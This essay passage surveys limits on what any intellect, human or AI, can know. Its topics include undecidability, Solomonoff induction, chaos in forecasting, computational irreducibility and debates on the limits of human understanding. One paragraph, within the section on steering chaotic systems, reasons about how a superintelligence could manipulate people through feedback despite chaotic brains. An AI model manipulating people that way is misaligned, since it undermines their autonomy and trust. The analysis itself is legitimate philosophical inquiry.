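Alfred Tarski's theorem of the 1930s concerns truth instead of proof. In a language that can express arithmetic, no formula True(x) satisfies the following condition for every sentence P:

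```
True(code number of P)   if and only if   P
```

A language that can express arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Such a definition would require True(code number of S) to hold exactly when S does, for every sentence S, but the language would contain a sentence L that holds exactly when True(code number of L) does not. The richer language of set theory can define truth for arithmetic, but defining truth for set theory requires a still richer language. A reasoner who keeps to one such language can't even define which of its sentences are true.

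Knowing every truth of arithmetic is still a coherent idea. The truths form a well-defined set, and S(215) is a particular whole number regardless of what anyone can prove about it. But a finite memory cannot hold infinitely many truths, so a machine that knew them all would have to produce each one on request, and could therefore decide every question in arithmetic.

If "every truth" means every truth about anything, there may be no such totality to know. The philosopher Patrick Grim argued this using Georg Cantor's theorem that any set has more subsets than members. Suppose there were a set of all truths. For each of its subsets, there is a separate truth about whether that subset contains the truth that 1 + 1 = 2. There would then be more truths than the set contains, which contradicts the supposition. Alvin Plantinga replied that one can speak of all truths without supposing that they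 form a set. Grim's argument is a good reason to be wary of the phrase "every truth", but it gives little reason to doubt that a machine could know a great deal.

### Whether new axioms get round the limits

Mathematicians can always adopt another axiom. If they trust ZF, they have reason to trust that ZF is consistent, and with that as an axiom they can prove that the 215-state machine never halts. But the enlarged system also leaves a statement undecided. In 1939 Turing studied the effect of adding consistency statements repeatedly, past every finite stage. He found that every true statement of the form "this machine never halts" becomes provable at some stage, but only if one describes that stage in the right way. Choosing the right description requires already knowing whether the machine halts.

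Some open questions have no equally natural axiom to settle them. The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove it, and set theorists disagree about whether it has a definite answer. If it does not, being unable to answer it does not make anyone's understanding of mathematics incomplete.

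Stronger axioms can also make some proofs much shorter. Gödel announced a theorem of this kind in 1936. One modern version compares ZF with the system formed by adding the axiom that ZF is consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some statement has a shortest proof of k symbols in the stronger system and a shortest proof of more than f(k) symbols in ZF. In 1987 the logician George Boolos published a numerical example, an argument that takes about a page in second-order logic, which allows statements about arbitrary properties. Its shortest proof in a standard first-order system has at least as many symbols as the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos.

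An AI that reasoned from stronger axioms could have a short proof of something that people could never prove from theirs, even with a computer as large as the universe. This is the closest logic comes to supporting the idea of a mind with insights closed to others. But people could still read the proof. They would lack only a reason to accept the stronger axioms, and even much more computing power might not give them one.

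Another reply is that the theorems apply only to systems that follow rules consistently, and that minds are not such systems. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that a Gödel sentence is true when no program in their position could prove it, so human understanding cannot be computation. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he and most experts consider Penrose's conclusion incorrect. The usual objection is that the Gödel sentence is true only if the axioms are consistent. A program can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can, and neither has a guarantee that the full set of principles it reasons from is consistent.

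Giving up certainty helps a little. A machine can answer "it never halts" to every halting question while it runs the program, and change its answer if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always right. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold studied such trial-and-error machines in 1965. But an observer can't always tell whether the current answer is the last, and the method fails on questions with more layers of "for every" and "there is".

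Most of the questions people care about may still have answers within reach. Tarski proved that an algorithm can settle every question in elementary geometry, though it can be hopelessly slow. The usual axioms were enough to determine S(5) and to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Someone had earlier encoded the hypothesis in a 744-state machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false, so the proof also shows that this machine runs forever. These results don't show how often interesting questions will turn out to be undecidable, because we can't generally tell whether an unsolved question has no proof or has one that nobody has found.

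### The best explanation

Daniel Wilkenfeld, a philosopher of science, proposed in 2019 that understanding is a kind of compression. Roughly, one person understands a thing better than another if the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. A student who remembers Newton's law of gravitation and how to apply it understands the planets better than one who memorises tables of their positions. If this account is right, complete comprehension might seem to mean having the shortest description of everything.

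The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a program can list, there is a number c such that the axioms cannot prove "K(x) > c" for any particular string x, even though K(x) is greater than c for all but finitely many strings.

To prove this, suppose a program of 10,000 bits can list everything that the axioms prove. Now suppose we add an instruction to stop at the first theorem of the form "K(x) > 20,000" and print x. The instruction needs perhaps another hundred bits, mostly to recognise such a theorem. If the program ever stopped, a program of only about 10,100 bits would have printed a string of complexity above 20,000, which is impossible. So it never stops, and the axioms prove no such theorem.

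A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, but nobody could prove from these axioms that its complexity is above 20,000. Similarly, an AI might find a very compact theory of a large body of data, and that theory might even be the shortest possible, but beyond a fixed level of complexity the AI could not prove that it was the shortest.

Some problems have no fastest algorithm. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that for any computable speed-up, there is a yes-or-no problem such that for every program that solves it, there is another that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. If the speed-up is exponential and the first program takes t steps, the second takes at most log₂ t steps on those inputs. There is also a third program that is faster than the second by the same margin, and so on without end.

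Blum constructed his problems to have no fastest program, and there is in general no way to compute the faster program from the slower one. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search method for problems whose answers are quick to check. It is as fast as any other correct method, apart from the time spent on checking and a constant factor that may be enormous. Blum's theorem therefore shows that not every problem has a best method, but many useful problems may well have one.

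Even an ideal of perfect reasoning is hard to define. Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. No machine can carry it out exactly. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a forum post, argues that even a more powerful version would fall short. Suppose aliens present a box that they say can tell whether any sentence in some formal language is true. By Tarski's theorem, the language contains no finite description of such a box, so a reasoner whose hypotheses are all in that language gives the aliens' claim zero probability, no matter how many tests the box passes. A person would give the claim a small probability and raise it as the box passed more tests. One commenter replied that it may be better to assume that no physics of this kind exists. That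 may be sensible in practice, but it means accepting that the method is ideal only for some universes.

### Undecidable questions in physics

Physics has undecidable questions of its own. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide for every material whether it has a spectral gap, which is a difference in energy between its lowest state and the next one up. The gap strongly affects how a material behaves at low temperatures. Their proof uses an infinite square grid of quantum particles, each acting only on its neighbours, with forces designed so that the lowest-energy state encodes the history of a Turing machine. Whether there is a gap depends on whether the machine halts. Cubitt and Pérez-García, with Johannes Bausch and Angelo Lucia, later extended the result to a single line of particles, as *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory*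 (2022) notes.

Real materials are finite and any finite grid is computable, so no piece of metal has an undecidable gap. The same paper mentions the objection that this makes the undecidability meaningless. But physicists usually study small samples and extrapolate. In the grids that Cubitt, Pérez-García and Wolf built, the material can seem to be one kind at every size up to some threshold and then turn out to be the other, and no computable formula gives an upper limit for the threshold. Even a researcher who knows every force in the grid exactly has no general way of telling when to trust the extrapolation.

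Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) draw the much stronger conclusion, in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, that the universe cannot be a computer simulation. They assume that a final theory of quantum gravity would be a finite, consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic. The theorems of Gödel, Tarski and Chaitin would then apply to it, so some physical truths could not be derived from it. Faizal and colleagues propose adding a "non-algorithmic" source of truth from outside the theory, and appeal to Lucas and Penrose for the idea that minds have access to it.

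*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that a process can run even if we cannot prove everything about it. A laptop can run rule 110, a cellular automaton as simple as those that Finzi and colleagues used, although no algorithm can answer every question about how its patterns will develop. A universe could run on rules of that sort, and its inhabitants could write the rules down in a few lines.

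Faizal and colleagues also misread Chaitin's theorem, taking it to mean that every sufficiently complex sentence is undecidable. If n is a random number of a million digits, "n = n" is a very complex sentence, but its proof takes one line. They claim, without deriving it, that unprovable sentences correspond to physical facts, such as the detailed state of a particular black hole. Their argument still supports the conclusion that nobody could deduce every consequence of a final theory, but this is not an objection to the theory's existence.

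Kiefer (2023), in *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything*, concludes that nobody can ever decide whether a theory is final unless space and time come in discrete units. An AI might therefore have the right laws without being able to show that no deeper ones exist.

### Knowing oneself

In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert proved limits on prediction while assuming almost nothing about the laws of nature. He describes a device by two functions of the universe's entire history, u. X(u) is how someone set the device up, including the question they put to it, and Y(u) is its answer, yes or no. The device can infer a quantity if, for every possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?"

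Wolpert proved that no device can correctly infer every quantity. Suppose a device answers by lighting a green lamp for yes and a red lamp for no, and someone asks whether the red lamp will light. Either answer would be wrong. This holds however much memory or speed the device has, and whether it predicts, observes or remembers. Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot each infer the other's answers if every combination of their setups is possible. At most one of them could be the all-knowing intellect Laplace imagined, and even that one would fail on questions about its own answers.

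*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites an extension of this work which concludes that nothing inside the universe can model the universe completely. It also lists Löb's theorem of 1955, another obstacle to self-knowledge. If a set of axioms of the kind Gödel considered proves "if P can be proved from these axioms, then P is true", it also proves P. So an AI that reasoned only from such axioms could not prove in general that whatever it proves is true. It could prove this only for statements it could prove anyway.

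A more limited kind of self-knowledge is possible. Writing a program that prints its own complete text is a standard programming exercise, and an AI could store and study a copy of its source code. But one part of its memory could not hold a perfect record of the whole memory's current contents, because a part has fewer possible states than the whole. The AI also could not reliably forecast its own answers when the forecast affects the answer. People are in the same position when they try to predict a choice they are about to make, and few would say that this alone prevents them from understanding themselves.

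### What maximal understanding could be

In 2015, the epistemologist Christoph Kelp defined maximal understanding of a phenomenon as knowledge of it that is fully comprehensive and as well connected as possible, so that one also knows how the facts support and explain each other. On his account, the closer someone's knowledge comes to this, the better they understand the phenomenon. To count as understanding it, they must come close enough to carry out the tasks the context calls for, given the necessary skills and suitable conditions.

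Complete comprehension of a small subject is possible, or nearly possible. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 possible positions, and a patient person can learn which of them are won, lost or drawn and see why. The two-state busy beaver is similar. No machine can know every truth of arithmetic, and it is not obvious what coming closer to that would mean. A schoolchild and a superintelligence would each be missing infinitely many truths, so they are equal by a simple count of what is missing. To rank them sensibly, one has to decide which truths matter and how much, and the theorems of logic do not help with that.

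Kelp's lower standard avoids the problem because it refers to tasks. An AI system could conceivably understand physics well enough to design any feasible experiment, predict the result as precisely as is physically possible and explain the prediction. This goal is coherent, and no undecidability theorem rules it out for a suitable list of tasks. Several systems could meet the standard at once, and a longer list of tasks could always raise it.

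## What physics allows an intellect to infer and predict

Suppose an AI system has watched the sky for a year. If it tries to infer the laws that govern air and water, several laws may fit the same observations. Deriving from those laws how storms form may take more steps than anyone can carry out. If the system tries to predict whether it will rain in Paris on 1 March, an error too small to measure may grow until the forecast is worthless.

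### Three frames of a falling apple

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. If it saw a bent blade of grass, it might guess general relativity from a single frame. He uses the story to argue that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. In it, the people of an Earth where the average IQ is 140 receive a picture of 4,194,304 bits, encoded in flickering stars, and more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. They work out much of the senders' physics from a few pictures, though they have to make a major revision after the third.

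He accepts that data limit what can be inferred. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the probability left among the surviving hypotheses. But with repeated halving, twenty bits can pick one hypothesis out of a million, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits.

Yudkowsky's ideal of perfect inference is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats all observations as one string of bits and predicts the next bit as follows:

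1. Consider every program that could print a string of bits.
2. Give a program of k bits the weight 1/2ᵏ, so that each extra bit of length halves the weight.
3. Drop every program whose output contradicts the observations so far.
4. Add up the weights of the surviving programs that print 0 next, and of those that print 1 next. The two totals give the odds.

For example, a 20-bit program that repeats "01" forever and a 30-bit program that prints 010101 and then only 1s would both produce the sequence 010101. The first has a weight of about one in a million, and the second about one in a billion. If these were the only two programs, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the next bit is 0.

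Prediction error can be measured in bits, so that predicting a fair coin toss adds one bit and a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing. If a program of k bits produces the data, the method's total error over all time is at most k bits more than that of someone who knew the program from the start. If the laws of nature fit into a kilobyte, learning them would add at most about 8,000 bits of error, far fewer than the bits in a photograph. But the program must also describe the camera, the apple and the light, which may take many more bits than the laws do.

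No machine can carry out this method because of the halting problem, which means that no algorithm can always tell whether a long-running program will ever print its next bit. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, also explains why no computable substitute can match it, using an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a string by always choosing the next bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. A computer can generate this string by running the predictor, yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. So every computable predictor, including a superintelligent one, will miss some patterns that a computer can produce.

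### What the frames can distinguish

In video filmed at 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest has fallen 0, 5.4 and 21.8 millimetres in the first three frames. Any three positions at equal intervals fit some constant acceleration, so these measurements cannot show whether the acceleration is constant.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that longer videos would not help much either. The footage would also fit a camera in a steadily accelerating spaceship, or ground that pulls on everything with a constant force. Newton's theory requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. It also implies that two apples attract each other, but a webcam would show them falling side by side. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze would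 push on them billions of times harder. (titotal's figure for the distance is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.)

| Rival hypotheses | Observation that separates them |
|---|---|
| An accelerating spaceship, or a planet's gravity | Near a planet, objects far apart fall along slightly converging lines |
| A constant pull, or one that weakens with distance | The Moon accelerates towards the Earth far less than an apple does |
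| Newton's theory, or general relativity | Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts |

Astronomers needed many decades of telescope records to find the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which is measured in arcseconds (1/3,600 of a degree). titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass were generated by software that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity, so an AI that deduced general relativity from them would be wrong about the world they show.

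Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that he wrote only that the AI would consider general relativity, whereas titotal takes him to mean that it would think the theory fairly likely. On the defenders' reading he is right, but seeing the apple contributes little, because Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis before the first frame arrives.

Another reply concerns priors, the probabilities that a reasoner assigns before seeing the data. Einstein's equations are short for someone fluent in the geometry of curved space, and Solomonoff's weights penalise long programs, not slow ones. Even the spaceship is less of an embarrassment than it looks, because Einstein took the resemblance between gravity and acceleration as his starting point in 1907. The effect of priors on the dispute is easy to calculate:

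```
odds after the frames = odds before × P(frames if relativity) / P(frames if Newton)
```

Both theories predict the same pixels, so the fraction is 1 and the frames don't change the odds. These stay at about 10³⁰ to 1 against general relativity if its program is 100 bits longer than Newton's, and about 10³⁰ to 1 in its favour if its program is 100 bits shorter. Which program is shorter depends on the programming language, and Sterkenburg notes that for any particular data the choice of language can make an arbitrarily large difference. He also doubts that the method justifies a preference for simpler hypotheses, because its guarantee of eventual success requires only that every hypothesis gets some weight, not that the short ones get the most.

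titotal therefore has the better of the argument about knowledge. A stronger reasoner could list the candidate theories sooner and choose a decisive experiment sooner, but somebody would still have to point a telescope at Mercury. Even ideal data would not always be enough, since extracting a law from them can be NP-hard.

### A rule with a shortcut and a rule without a known one

Even when the consequences of a known law are decidable, they may take too long to work out. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software entrepreneur, calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can learn its outcome appreciably faster than by running it step by step. Two cellular automata show the difference between processes that have such a shortcut and those that don't.

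Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. A single 1 grows like this:

```
000010000
000101000
001000100
010101010
100000001
```

After four steps, only two 1s remain, each four cells from the start, because the contributions to the cells in between arrive in pairs and cancel. The same cancellation works for any starting row and any number of steps that is a power of two, so one can jump 4, 8 or 1,024 steps at once. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven jumps cover a million steps, and the final value of a cell depends on only 128 cells of the starting row. Direct simulation would take about a trillion updates.

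*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses "grasp" for how well a system performs with a given amount of work, and "grind" for success that takes a lot of work. Anyone who learns the shortcut for Rule 90 gains the grasp it provides, even if someone else found it. The paper also describes a different kind of shortcut, Gosper's Hashlife algorithm for the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton. Hashlife stores blocks of cells with their later states, and when a block recurs, it looks up the result instead of simulating the block again.

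Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. The "at least one" prevents the cancellation, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column of cells below a single starting 1: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether 0s and 1s are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least about n steps of work. Running the rule directly takes about n² updates. The first billion cells of the column contain 500,025,038 ones and show no repetition.

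Mathematicians have proved only a little of what these numbers suggest. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of 1s, no column ever settles on a single value. Whether a column could end up alternating between 0 and 1 is still open. On the second question, *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if coin tosses decide the starting row, every later cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but this does not settle the case where the starting row has a single 1. On the third question, there is no useful lower bound, so a shortcut might exist. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) points out that any method needing fewer than n² updates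 would already be of interest.

Irreducibility is a sound concept. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) formally defines it and proves that no computation can give the result of a process that meets the definition faster than simulating it. The hierarchy theorem also guarantees that some processes have no large shortcut, but it is hard to show that a particular natural-looking process is one of them. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) notes that nobody had rigorously done so even for favourite candidates such as Rule 110.

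Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple, including human and artificial minds, perform equally sophisticated computations, so none can systematically predict what another will do. Wolfram concludes in *Can AI Solve Science?* that AI will never solve all of science. He trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. The network continued the simple regions correctly but got the complicated ones only roughly right.

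The principle is a conjecture, and one small network is weak evidence for it. Wolfram himself expects irreducible processes to contain endless "pockets of reducibility", aspects that someone can predict without computing every step, and he thinks AI could help to find them. If he is right, a stronger system would have plenty to discover. Where no shortcut exists, it would still have to compute every step, and its only advantage would be speed. It could run Rule 30 further in an afternoon than people could in a lifetime.

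### Ten more days of forecast

Weather forecasters know the laws of air and water well, and computers can use them to simulate the weather faster than it unfolds. The forecasters' biggest problem is knowing the starting state precisely enough, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system.

The simplest example has a state between 0 and 1. Every day the state doubles, and any whole number in front of the point disappears. In binary, doubling moves each digit one place to the left:

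```
day 0:  0.1011001...
day 1:  0.011001...
day 2:  0.11001...
```

Nothing here is random, but each day uses up one binary digit of the original measurement. Somebody who measured ten digits knows nothing about the state after ten days. Forecasting ten more days requires ten more digits, which means measuring 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as finely. If the state is a position along a metre, measuring it to a millimetre gives about 10 days of forecast. Measuring it to the width of an atom, ten million times as finely, gives about 33. More intelligence doesn't extend the forecast, because the only calculation is repeated doubling.

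Heninger and Johnson use this growth in uncertainty to argue that performance on some tasks has a low limit, even for unlimited intelligence. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurements, and chaos can enlarge uncertainty from the scale of atoms to visible size surprisingly quickly. They estimate that weather simulations are useful for about ten days, after which historical averages do better. The statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable, so we can predict that January in Paris will be colder than July, but in some systems the statistics change unpredictably too.

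The real atmosphere is harder to predict than the doubling example suggests, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks.

Heninger and Johnson report that, within that limit, large simulations of the atmosphere have become consistently better at forecasting a few days ahead, along a trend that looks linear. They guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder. The doubling system behaves similarly, since each extra day of forecast requires halving the starting error again. A stronger system could presumably keep improving weather forecasts up to the limit, but the resources required would rise steeply.

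### Steering instead of predicting

An engineer who cannot predict a system may still be able to control it. Suppose an engineer wants the doubling system to keep alternating between 1/3 and 2/3. Unless the system starts exactly on this cycle, it drifts away within days if left alone. But if the engineer measures the state to within a thousandth each day, and can shift it by up to three thousandths, they can keep it within two thousandths of the cycle indefinitely. This takes only a few new digits of measurement each day, whereas predicting the state on day 1,000 takes a thousand digits at the start. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can hold many chaotic systems to a regular cycle in this way.

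People also redesign things so that prediction matters less. A sea wall protects a town even if no one knows when the next storm will come. Wolfram observes that much of technology is built around processes whose outcomes are easy to compute. A more capable designer could presumably build more of the world that way.

This weakens one of Heninger and Johnson's conclusions. They note that single neurons can behave chaotically, and suggest that if whole brains do too, a superintelligence would find people harder to manipulate. Such chaos would prevent it from planning a year of conversations in advance, but a manipulator hears each answer before choosing the next sentence, so it can correct its course. Chaos protects best against someone who gets no feedback or cannot intervene. Steering a hurricane would be much harder for a superintelligence, because it would require either enormous energy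 or an accurate forecast of what small nudges would do.

### Whether mathematics needs nature too

Jutla and Sharma (2026) argue in *Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough* that a reasoner with only axioms and a computer would not get far in mathematics, even though it would need no instruments. They conclude from the theorems on undecidable and intractable problems that mathematicians make progress by recognising patterns, and that the richest source of patterns is nature, which has in effect been computing for billions of years.

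Their main case is the vibrating string. In the middle of the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli proposed that any shape of a plucked string is a sum of smooth waves, as a musician hears a note together with its overtones. For a string plucked in the middle to a height of 1, with x running from 0 to π, the sum is:

```
height(x) = (8/π²) · (sin x − sin 3x / 9 + sin 5x / 25 − ...)
```

At the midpoint, one term gives 81% of the true height, two give 90% and three give 93%. Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange rejected the idea because no single smooth formula of the kind they accepted has a corner. In 1807 Joseph Fourier needed such sums to calculate how heat spreads through solids, and claimed that they could represent even temperatures with sudden jumps. Lagrange objected again, and mathematicians spent more than a century working out when Fourier was right. Along the way they developed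 new theories of integration and, through Georg Cantor, set theory.

The history is good evidence that physics has inspired mathematics, but Jutla and Sharma want to show that mathematics cannot do without physics. The Greeks studied ellipses long before Johannes Kepler found that planets move in them. Jutla and Sharma answer that pure reason never connected ellipses to planetary motion, and that Kepler gave up circles only because his best circular model missed Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars by eight minutes of arc. That explains how astronomers found the right orbit, but not where the mathematics of ellipses came from. Nikolai Lobachevsky also developed non-Euclidean geometry long before physicists used it. Jutla and Sharma trace the original problem to surveying, but concede that the case does not support them. If a connection that distant counts, it is hard to think of any mathematics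 that would refute their thesis.

Jutla and Sharma also call axiomatic set theory largely sterile for the rest of science. Yet Turing devised his universal machine to answer a question from David Hilbert's programme of putting mathematics on axioms, and computers followed. Jutla and Sharma reply that people had carried out calculations by hand for millennia, so the machine had a physical model. In *The next Fourier transform*, Fanelli (2026) argues that Fourier's sums were important because they let methods pass between problems that had seemed unrelated. Galois theory, another of Fanelli's cases, did something similar by linking equations to symmetry, and it grew out of algebra.

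The appeal to undecidability is the weakest part of the argument. Patterns from nature cannot make an undecidable question decidable, and a mathematician proves one theorem at a time, so doesn't need a method that works for all of them. Jutla and Sharma argue more convincingly that blind search is hopeless and that a discoverer needs a large stock of ideas. They see this as one reason language models are so large, since the models absorb the ideas that people have already taken from nature. They describe present systems as good at recombining known concepts but not at inventing fundamentally new ones, and leave open whether an AI would need direct contact with nature to invent them.

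An intellect can also study artificial worlds defined by simple rules or axioms. Wolfram found Rule 30 in the early 1980s by listing simple rules and running them on a computer, and its behavior was more complicated than he had expected. In 2000 he searched through possible axioms and found one, with six operations, from which all of elementary logic follows. A system with more computing power could explore far more of these worlds than people can, without a telescope or a laboratory.

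## Whether human understanding has a ceiling

An AI system that explored millions of artificial worlds would discover far more than people could on their own. Philosophers disagree about whether people could understand all of its discoveries if someone explained them well enough.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that people can understand anything that can be understood. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes. He argues that if brains lack only speed and memory, people can make up the shortage with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If brains lack something that no computer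 can supply, then only superhumans could explain part of the world, and Deutsch regards that idea as an appeal to the supernatural.

The first half of this dilemma relies on the universality of machines. In *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch says that aliens could have faster computers with more memory than ours, but no other advantage. He applies the same reasoning to brains in *David Deutsch*, an interview by Patel. If mathematical insight depended on some special part of the brain, a device could compute the signals that part sends and pass them to the rest of the brain. Someone born without that part could then have the insight too.

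Patel objected that over a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a literacy survey, meaning they could not total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that most of them lack ideas and motivation, not hardware, much as an English speaker may never learn Mandarin for lack of motivation.

Nobody has proved that explanations have a counterpart to Turing's universal machine, or even defined them precisely enough to try. A universal computer runs whatever program it receives, whereas a person has to come up with the right ideas. The second half of the dilemma also needs more argument, because monkeys cannot understand electrons, yet electrons are not supernatural. Deutsch would say that monkeys create no explanations at all, while people have crossed a threshold that lets them understand anything that can be explained. His claim about the threshold is a conjecture, and his book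 only tentatively assumes that the abilities that make someone a person all arrive together.

Even if he is right, he makes an exception for speed and memory, which are exactly what lesser systems lack. Version 3 of the claim could therefore hold for people with ordinary tools, even if the AI does not differ from them in kind. A person who added enough hardware to catch up would no longer be the lesser system.

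### Rats, monkeys and bees

The best-known definition of the opposing view comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it a grasp of that property or theory. Such a mind may still notice that something needs explaining. For example, a creature that could form only ideas copied from its perceptions would never arrive at the theory of atoms, but the behaviour of matter might still puzzle it.

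McGinn thinks people cannot understand how brains produce consciousness. He argues that we can observe our experiences through introspection, but not how they depend on the brain. He also argues that we could use a full theory of this connection to learn what echolocation is like for a bat, which people cannot conceive. He calls the long failure to find such a theory "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

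The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls the existence of mysteries a truism of biology. Rats never learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept. The genes that let people grow arms also prevent them from growing wings, and Chomsky expects minds to have limits of the same sort.

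Tools let people exceed some of their biological limits. Aircraft carry them across oceans, and Chomsky himself notes that instruments sometimes let people navigate as well as ants and bees. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) objects that arguments like Chomsky's concern a single unaided brain, whereas scientists work with notation, computers and colleagues. Rats have none of these, so they are a poor guide to what scientists can achieve.

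Boudry and his co-authors also distinguish having an accurate theory from being able to picture what it describes. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. To count its edges, imagine moving a cube in a direction at right angles to all three of its own. The cube has 12 edges in its old position and 12 in its new one, and each of its 8 corners traces out one more:

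```
edges of a tesseract            = 2 × 12 + 8  = 32
edges of its 5D counterpart     = 2 × 32 + 16 = 80
```

Nobody can picture a tesseract as they picture a cube. But anyone who follows this argument can explain it and reuse it in five dimensions, so they understand it in the sense used here. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) similarly argues against McGinn that feeling baffled does not show that the correct theory is out of reach.

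Chomsky recalls that Newton found it absurd for bodies to attract each other without contact, although his own theory required it. Chomsky thinks later physicists lowered the goals of science by accepting theories they could understand, even if the world those theories described made no intuitive sense. If an AI's physics were as strange to us as gravity was to Newton, people could still learn it and build things with it.

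### Whether human mathematics is narrower than it seems

Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, suspects that the limits on human understanding go much deeper. Brains use a lot of energy, so he expects natural selection to have given people little more intelligence than hunting and gathering required. He also argues statistically from the billions of other species that have lived on Earth, all of which lacked the abilities needed to understand reality fully. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if all n cases so far have had some property, the probability that the next one has it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a billion species, that gives a 99.9999999% chance that people lack those abilities too.

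The rule assumes that we know of nothing that distinguishes the next case from the earlier ones. Applied to long division, which no other species does, the same calculation would wrongly imply that humans almost certainly can't do it.

Wolpert argues that the form of mathematics may limit what people can understand. Every proof people have written and every sentence they speak is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. It would be remarkable luck if the medium people evolved for talking to each other could also express all of reality. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might also believe that its medium could express everything. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot even conceive of a question, and people may lack some equally basic mental tool. Mathematicians do study infinitely long sentences, but they define and reason about them in finite ones.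 Wolpert says that such definitions only refer to things people cannot hold in their minds.

Wolpert may be right, but an AI system would not obviously be better off, since its memory and outputs are also finite strings of symbols. His argument therefore casts more doubt on absolute comprehension, version 4 of the claim, than on people's ability to keep up with machines. He suggests that a computer more powerful than any Turing machine might escape the limit, but known physics gives little reason to expect one.

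He concedes that present human reasoning cannot settle the matter. His suggestions for finding out include making contact with extraterrestrials and designing more capable successors, whether biological or artificial. He expects such successors within 50 to 100 years and proposes asking them, though they would presumably have to reply in a finite string of symbols.

### Accurate explanations that nobody can follow

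In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people could not completely understand any fully accurate explanation of some decisions by an advanced AI. In one of his examples, a neural network uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. Listing all hundred with their weights would not help anyone understand the decision, while an explanation naming only the top two would omit 98 others that also affected it.

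This sets a very high standard for accuracy. The statement "The bank would have approved the loan if your debts had been a tenth lower" is useful to the applicant and can be completely true without mentioning the other 99 facts.

Yampolskiy adds that because some strings cannot be compressed, some decisions will have no exact explanation shorter than the system that made them. But incompressible strings are mostly patternless, like a record of coin tosses. If a decision is arbitrary in that way, the AI has no insight into it that people lack.

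He has also argued that a human mind, with its finite number of states, cannot fully understand a mind with many more. But a child who knows how to carry a digit understands a hundred-digit counter, which has 10¹⁰⁰ states.

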